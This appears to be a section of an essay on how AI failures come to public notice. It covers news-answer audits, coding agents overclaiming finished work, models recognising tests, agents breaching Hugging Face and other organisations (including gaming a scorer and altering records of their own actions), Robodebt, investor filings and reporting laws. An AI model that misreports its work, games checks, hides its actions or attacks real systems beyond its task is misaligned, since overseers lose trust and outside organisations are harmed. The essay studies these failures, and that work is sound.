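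The largest check of this kind is *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (October 2025), by the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC. Journalists at 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries put questions about the news to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. They assessed about 3,000 answers in 14 languages and found at least one significant problem in 45%. Sourcing problems were the most common. In 31% of answers they were serious, such as a missing source or one that did not support the claim. Major accuracy errors, including invented details and outdated information, affected 20% of answers. Gemini did worst, with significant problems in 76% of its answers, largely because of its sourcing.

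The journalists work for organisations that compete with AI assistants for readers, so they may have been strict. They also knew the stories, so they could find errors that an ordinary reader would miss. The answers date from the middle of 2025, and the assistants have changed a lot since. Still, hardly any of these errors became a story of its own. The coverage was about the percentage, which was known only because the broadcasters had organised the check.

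Many of these errors are failures of ability. An assistant that gives an outdated name for a minister probably just has old information. Errors in summaries become alignment-relevant when they lean consistently in one direction. *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research* (Uwe Peters and Benjamin Chin-Yee, 2025) compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the scientific texts they were based on. Most of the models tended to turn limited findings into general ones, such as by reporting that a treatment works when the researchers had said only that it worked in the patients they studied. The odds of such a generalisation were nearly five times as high in the models' summaries as in human-written ones, and most models still overgeneralised when the prompt asked for accuracy.

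Each change to a sentence is small and makes the summary easier to read. A doctor who reads hundreds of these summaries could become overconfident about many treatments without ever seeing a sentence that looked wrong.

### Reports of work that nobody did

Coding agents, which edit files and run programs for developers, often report work they have not done. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, gave 12 models five tasks that involved reviewing a set of files, and compared each agent's final report with the log of what it had opened. In 67.9% of 1,140 runs, the agent did not look at every file, even though reading a single line counted as looking. In 80.4% of those runs, the report either claimed a full review or did not mention the skipped files. Agents that falsely claimed a full review missed planted defects about 1.8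 times as often as agents that had looked at everything. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, sampled 435 reports from developers' real sessions and found a false or unsupported claim in 162 of them (37%). They also studied nearly 300 cases in which a user had challenged a claim and the agent had admitted it was wrong. Dealing with the problem took an average of 4.3 more messages from the user and about 13 minutes of the agent's time. Neither study shows that the agents meant to deceive anyone, but one would expect reports to err towards success this often if training had rewarded the appearance of finished work. Developers who believe such a report have no reason to complain until something breaks, and by then they may not connect the fault with the report.

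### Models that recognise a test

Developers and outside evaluators try to find failures like these by testing models before release. A test is less informative if the model can tell it is being tested. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) points out that a model might behave well because it is being tested, or badly because it detects that its actions in a simulation have no real consequences. The test would then overstate or understate how safe the model is in ordinary use.

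Models can often distinguish test prompts from ordinary ones. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that the internal activity of all six models it examined represented the two differently. It is less clear whether this changes what models do. The studies reviewed in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) found effects that differed in size and direction from model to model. Models that mention being in a test often behave more safely, but this is only a correlation. In one group of models, adding such remarks to their reasoning or removing them had at most a small effect on their answers.

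The doubt has already affected at least one safety assessment. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reports that an outside evaluator declined to give a verdict on a model's alignment because the model appeared to recognise the evaluation. This is hard to turn into a news story because there is no harmful output to quote, no victim and no verdict. It matters because a good test result for sycophancy or false reporting is weaker evidence if the model behaves differently with real users.

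### Are these harms just small?

Journalists may ignore most of these failures because they do little damage, and some of the evidence supports this. AI advice made people less entrenched on average in Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, Vohra and Ravikiran found no reliable bias in 36 comparisons, and the preference for certain cover letters shrank to about a tenth of a point once the evaluators saw a CV. Thirteen minutes of extra work is only a nuisance, and putting each of these failures on the front page would mislead readers.

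But small harms often become news. Yuanbao's insults hurt one user's feelings, and the Chevrolet dealer in Watsonville didn't lose a car. If reporters ignored failures for being small, they would have ignored these too.

A small average can also hide a serious harm to a few people. In the hiring example, a gap of three points means that bias costs three in every 100 applicants from the disadvantaged group their chance at the job and leaves the other 97 unaffected. If a million people from that group applied through such systems, 30,000 of them would be turned away because of the bias.

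The harm is worse for those few if many employers use the same model. Suppose 100 people from the disadvantaged group each apply to 20 employers. If the employers decide independently, each applicant loses an average of 0.6 interviews to the bias, which most of them can make up elsewhere. If all 20 employers use one model that always gives the same person the same result, the total is still 60 lost interviews, but three people lose all 20 of theirs and the others lose none. Using different models might not help much, because the nine evaluators in Pagan and colleagues' study ranked the candidates very similarly (the average correlation was 0.91 to 0.92). Much of that agreement must reflect real differences in the candidates' qualifications, but every evaluator also gave lower scores to the letters from the two free models.

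How serious sycophancy looks depends on the comparison. In the live chats, the effect was half a point on a seven-point scale, which sounds minor. The difference between 75% and 50% of people admitting fault sounds more serious, but it comes from comparing flattery with criticism, and no one checked whether the participants later made up with the other person. The studies of summaries and of test recognition measured errors and behaviour, not harm. Without a measure of harm, the lack of news stories is no evidence that the harm is small, because there would be just as few stories if it were large.

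## How do failures without these properties come to light?

Some failures reach the news without a shocking chat or an injured person. In the summer of 2026, AI companies admitted that their agents had broken into other organisations' computers during tests and research tasks. No customer had a screenshot to post, and the victims were institutions, but major news organisations still covered the incidents. That makes them a good test of the four-property hypothesis.

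### An attack without a known attacker

On 16 July 2026, Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, disclosed an intrusion it had stopped earlier that week. It said in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that an autonomous AI agent system had driven the attack "end to end". The intruder had reached some internal datasets and several credentials. Hugging Face did not know whose agents these were or, according to eSecurity Planet's *Hugging Face Discloses Autonomous AI Agent Attack*, which language model powered them.

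The Hugging Face breach made the news before anyone could name a culprit. On 20 July, Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) described it as apparently one of the first documented cases of an AI agent driving a cyberattack. The evidence was a log too long for a screenshot, with more than 17,000 automated actions according to KQED. But reporters had a new kind of attack to write about and a detailed statement from a credible victim.

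*OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) describes how OpenAI identified its own agents as the attackers. The company had been testing how well its models could hack, with some of their usual safeguards switched off. The attack peaked between 11 and 13 July. On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data. An internal monitoring tool raised an alert two days later. On 20 July, OpenAI found evidence that its own agents were responsible, and it said so publicly the next day.

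The full reports came out on 26 August. OpenAI published 37 pages, and two independent research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, published 91. They identified about 1,200 agents that had exchanged about 70,000 messages on an improvised message board. About 700 of those agents had joined the attack.

These reports also corrected OpenAI's account of why the models attacked Hugging Face. In its July announcement, OpenAI (2026) said the models had gone after the test's solutions so they could cheat. METR and Redwood found that the agents could already produce the answers and had attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked, so that they could trick it into accepting those answers as legitimate. Yet in September, Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, still described the attack as essentially an attempt to steal the answers. Stealing exam answers is a more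 familiar idea than tampering with a scorer, and easier to explain.

CyberScoop's *OpenAI* reports that the behaviour emerged in OpenAI's research environment more than two months before the attack, and that the company considered it a failure of alignment as much as of security. OpenAI had also missed or failed to act on several warning signs, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). The failure therefore went unreported from May until it damaged an outside company, which noticed and went public. METR and Redwood examined only 7 to 13 July, the period OpenAI had asked them to study, so the public history of the earlier weeks depends mostly on OpenAI's own account.

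### Breaches the victims had not noticed

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the search began on 23 July and covered 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. In six of those runs, the earliest in April, Claude got into the real systems of three organisations. Anthropic managed to contact two of them, and neither had noticed the intrusions.

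Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500. A reviewer who read 300 random runs would have had about a 99% chance of finding none of the six. The company that holds the logs can search far more. A random half of the runs would have had about a 98% chance of including at least one of the six. But two of the three incidents occurred in only one run each, and the chance of that half including both would have been only about 25%.

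Anthropic judged the incidents to be closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because its instructions had told Claude that the environment was a simulation without internet access. That explanation fits the four runs with Claude Opus 4.7 less well. In each of them, the model eventually concluded in its written reasoning that the target was real, but continued the attack. A newer research model stopped when it reached that conclusion. Continuing to attack a company known to be real seems relevant to alignment, even if the model also reasoned in two of the runs that the company must be part of the exercise. Anthropic has an interest in the milder reading, and said it was arranging for METR to review the transcripts.

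The Australian case took longer to become public. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) gives a timeline based on almost 100 pages of government emails and text messages. On 19 June, an internal OpenAI agent asked to research medical spending got into a statistics portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved public and non-public data. OpenAI had documented the incident by 12 August, after reviewing billions of agent runs. On 10 September, it emailed an address that Services Australia, the responsible agency, keeps for public tip-offs. Staff saw the email about 36 hours later, and the prime minister's office heard about the incident nine days after the email arrived.

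Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced the breach on 24 September. Jose and Thomas (2026) report in *Albanese calls OpenAI agent’s Medicare breach ‘unacceptable’* that the portal held aggregated statistics, not patients' records, and that the breach could be the first known case of an AI agent hacking a government website.

| | Hugging Face | Anthropic's three cases | Medicare portal |
|---|---|---|---|
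| Access | Peak on 11–13 July | From April | 19 June |
| Who found it first | The victim | The developer, in its logs | The developer, in its logs |
| Developer told the victim | After the victim had gone public | 27 July | 10 September |
| Public learned of it | 16 July | 30 July | 24 September |
| Delay | 3 to 5 days | 3 to 4 months for the earliest | 97 days |

The delay was by far the shortest when the victim, Hugging Face, noticed the attack. Hugging Face employs security specialists and chose to publish. If the agents had attacked only organisations that didn't notice, the public might have learned much later or not at all. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert on 19 July, so the company might have found the attack without Hugging Face's help, but Anthropic started looking only because OpenAI had gone public.

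### What replaced the missing properties

These cases show that a failure does not need a quotable output, a self-contained excerpt and a sympathetic individual to become news, though each property may still help.

Most of the coverage attributed the failures to specific companies, and this attribution was unusually reliable because the companies had named themselves. The victims were institutions rather than individuals. The quotations came from people rather than models. Albanese, for example, said that the agent had met blocks on the portal and "didn't accept no for an answer", which is as easy to repeat as any chatbot's insult. A few details from the logs would also suit a headline, such as the lead agent that named itself PHASEONE[BIG], but reporters got those weeks after the story broke.

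Novelty helped the first disclosure most. Anthropic's disclosure followed OpenAI's and its victims were anonymous, so the coverage presented it as part of a continuing story. Fortune (2026) introduced Anthropic as the second major AI lab that month to disclose such hacks, and the Associated Press report *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing* (Chan, 2026) also noted that the news came days after OpenAI's. Anthropic's breaches would probably have been news by themselves, but it's hard to say whether the tenth such disclosure will be.

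In all three cases, an organisation that had seen the evidence gave an official account. A reporter can quote a company's admission or a prime minister's statement without authenticating a log. The pattern is partly a selection effect, since nobody outside would have known about most of these breaches without such an account. Giving the account also lets the organisation control some of the timing and details. Anthropic did not name its victims, and the emails from Canberra show staff worrying that OpenAI might announce the Medicare breach before the government was ready.

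The agent incidents were also dramatic. Machines that break out of a test and attack a company resemble a familiar film plot. These incidents therefore can't show how a dull failure, such as a wrong number in a letter, becomes news.

### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme is a better comparison for dull failures. Its automated calculation was far simpler than a language model, but it made the same kind of error in hundreds of thousands of cases. From 2015, the government took welfare recipients' annual income from tax records, divided it by 26, and treated the result as their income in every fortnight. It then compared that figure with what they had reported earning each fortnight.

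Suppose someone earned $2,000 a fortnight for half the year and nothing in the other half, when they claimed benefits. The calculation spread their annual income of $26,000 evenly across the year, at $1,000 a fortnight. They therefore seemed to have hidden $1,000 a fortnight while on benefits, although they had reported everything correctly. The letter demanding repayment would fit in a screenshot, but it looked like any other debt notice, and a reader would have needed the person's payslips to see the error.

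Recipients began sharing their letters online around the end of 2016, and newspapers reported many of their cases. In January 2017 Rhys Cauzzo, a young man who had been receiving debt demands, died by suicide. His mother, Jenny Miller, spoke publicly about Robodebt, and the press reported his story within weeks. The scheme continued for almost three more years. By the time it ended, another mother, Kath Madgwick, had blamed it for the death of her son Jarrad.

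An early legal finding against the scheme also stayed out of public view. In March 2017, Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that heard welfare appeals, decided that averaged income could not by itself prove a debt, but the tribunal did not publish decisions at that level. An appeal would have moved the question to a more public forum, but the government did not appeal and kept sending notices. In 2019, it dropped the debt of the first person to bring a test case in the Federal Court. A second, Deanna Amato, won a court order in November 2019 declaring her debt unlawful, and the government abandoned the averaging method the same month. A class action led to repayments and compensation, and a royal commission, a public inquiry with strong legal powers, reported in July 2023, eight years after the scheme began.

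In between, reporters and campaigners kept public attention on the subject with individual cases and leaked documents. The named victims made the harm understandable, but it was the court order that forced the government to concede. The public still remembered the names, though. Bill Shorten, in a later speech as the responsible minister, spoke of "Rhys and Jarrad, Jenny and Kath" before mentioning the more than 430,000 people who had received unlawful notices.

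The Dutch childcare benefits affair followed a similar course. The tax authority wrongly accused thousands of parents of fraud, partly with the help of a risk-scoring model. A lawyer for some of the families, two persistent reporters and a few members of parliament pursued the case for years before the government resigned in January 2021. Both scandals came to light through people who were willing to keep working on the story long after it had stopped being new, rather than through a single striking event.

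### Audits, lawsuits and insiders

An audit can find a failure that none of the people affected could see, because the auditor compares many outputs. In 2018, Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested commercial programs that guess a person's sex from a photograph, and found far higher error rates for darker-skinned women than for lighter-skinned men. A follow-up a year later found that the companies they named had narrowed the gap. This is good evidence that an audit can lead to a fix without a scandal over any single output, although public criticism of the companies presumably contributed.

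Buolamwini and Gebru could run their test because anyone could submit photographs to the programs. Outsiders usually cannot submit thousands of applications to an employer's hiring model or read a company's training logs, so they can examine only what companies choose to share. METR and Redwood, for example, could study the Hugging Face attack because OpenAI gave them about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' written reasoning.

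Courts can compel an organisation to hand over evidence, which neither an auditor nor a reporter can do. But somebody has to sue, and they normally have to show that the failure harmed them. Lawsuits therefore suit families suing over a death and people sent a debt notice, but are of little use to a job applicant who has a 6% chance of having lost a job to a model's bias and no way of finding out. Defendants can also keep a failure quiet by settling, or by cancelling the disputed debt before a judge rules, as the Australian government did in the first Robodebt test case.

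Parliaments have similar powers. The Medicare timeline became public because Senator Fatima Payman asked for the correspondence and the minister tabled it in November.

Insiders may know about a failure years before anyone else. Government lawyers advised in 2014 that the method behind Robodebt did not fit the law, but the public learned the details of that advice only through the royal commission. CalMatters (2025) reports that from January 2026, California law protects AI company employees who speak up, if their work involves assessing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who thinks a chatbot flatters its users too much might not qualify. Whistleblowing also depends on someone noticing the failure, and apparently nobody at OpenAI knew for a week that its agents had breached Hugging Face.

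### What companies tell investors

Companies that sell securities to the American public must describe their material risks in filings with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). A risk is material if a reasonable investor would consider it important. Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Risks Count?*, tested whether these filings cover the harms that AI systems later cause.

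Researchers combined three incident databases and removed duplicates, leaving 9,001 incidents. For 1,901 of these, a company that had built or used the system had published filings both before and after the incident. Two language models, checked against human coders, sorted the incidents and the warnings in the filings into the same 24 types of risk. An incident counted as disclosed if the company had mentioned that type of risk beforehand or did so in its next regular filing. Half of the incidents were not disclosed.

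| Incidents | Type of risk missing from the filings |
|---|---|
| All 1,901 | 50% |
| System failures, such as errors and security holes | 33% |
| Social system harms, such as disinformation and concentrated power | 98% |
| Harm to individuals or organisations | 41% |
| Harm to groups | 53% |
| Harm to society | 78% |

Some of the same harms seem to be missing from both investor filings and newspapers. Two incidents from November 2024 involving Alphabet, Google's parent company, illustrate this. Alphabet's filings had warned of the type of risk involved when Gemini told the student in Michigan to die, an incident that had all four properties. The filings contained no matching warning for changes to Google's search algorithms that cut traffic to independent Turkish news sites by 60% to 80%. That incident lacked a quotable output, a useful screenshot and an individual victim.

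Allmendinger and colleagues explain the pattern by cost. A person who suffers discrimination or a breach of privacy can complain or sue, which puts the company at financial risk. When a harm is spread over the whole public, usually nobody has a claim. This explanation remains an interpretation, because they observed only what companies disclosed, not what the incidents cost. But chance does not explain the gap. When they shuffled the risk types among each company's incidents, the expected share of social system harms that companies had warned of beforehand was 29%, compared with an actual share of 1%.

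Even the 50% that counted as disclosed is a generous figure, because a general warning that AI may produce inaccurate output counts as disclosure of thousands of different errors. Companies reported only 33 of the 1,901 incidents (1.7%) in these filings as having happened. Meta, for example, added problems with AI agents to its list of risks without acknowledging that such a problem had already occurred. The share of incidents with no matching warning fell from 68% in 2022 to 26% in the first half of 2026, but this may only be because companies now include more warnings about AI.

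The study's incidents come mainly from press reports, so it shows that filings omit much of what reporters had already found, but it cannot show whether filings reveal failures that reporters missed. The sample also leaves out OpenAI, which does not file with the SEC, though it was involved in more incidents than any company in the sample except Alphabet.

### What the law makes companies report

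A legal duty to report could uncover failures that interest neither journalists nor investors. Mengesha and colleagues found that, as of May 2026, only the European Union, California and New York had adopted such duties specifically for AI.

| Law | Who reports | What they report | Deadline | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" | Serious incidents, to the EU's AI Office | Without undue delay | Not required |
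| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Mainly developers of high-risk systems, such as hiring software | Serious incidents, to national authorities | Usually 15 days, less for deaths and the gravest cases | Not required |
| California, SB 53 | Developers of the most advanced models | Critical safety incidents, to the state's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | A yearly anonymised report |
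| New York, RAISE Act (from 2027) | Large developers of such models | Safety incidents, to the state | 72 hours | Not required |

The EU's definition of a serious incident is the broadest. It covers death and serious damage to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, serious harm to property or the environment, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. A discriminatory hiring model could therefore qualify, if its developer detects the discrimination. Ordinary sycophancy, overconfident summaries and false reports of finished work would rarely qualify. The EU has postponed its main rules for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, so Article 73 will probably produce few reports before then.

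California's threshold is much higher. O'Melveny, a law firm, lists four kinds of critical safety incident. Two, theft of a model and loss of control over one, count only if someone dies or is injured. The third is harm from a catastrophic risk, which a California Assembly committee describes as one that would cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring.

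The Hugging Face attack was an early test of this law, which did not cover it. At a hearing on 10 August, an official of the Office of Emergency Services said the hack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting, according to Mission Local. The agents had altered records of their own actions to fool the scorer, but the statute covers deception only if it shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe, and nobody had died or been injured. Pho (2026), in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reports that Scott Wiener, the state senator behind the law, considers the gap a mistake. OpenAI itself asked California to expand the law's safeguards, as Chen (2026) reported in August in *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*.

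Under SB 53, the largest developers must send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models, normally every three months, according to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*. This requirement could have been relevant to the OpenAI agents, which were running in a research environment, not in a product. But the summaries concern catastrophic risk, and under the statute, as Counsel Stack reproduces it, the state must restrict them to staff who need to know.

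Keeping failure reports secret is partly justified. A report may describe a security hole that nobody has repaired, and companies may admit more if competitors and reporters cannot read it. A regulator can still act on a confidential report, but reporters, researchers and other developers cannot learn from it, and the public cannot tell whether the regulator did anything. Robodebt, for example, continued long after its failure was known, while the tribunal decisions on it went unpublished.

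*What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* explains that incident reports under the law are exempt from public-records requests. From January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services will give the governor and legislature an anonymised summary of the reports each year. Readers may learn from it that a certain kind of failure has occurred, but not which company's model was responsible, so they cannot avoid that product or check whether its developer fixed it.
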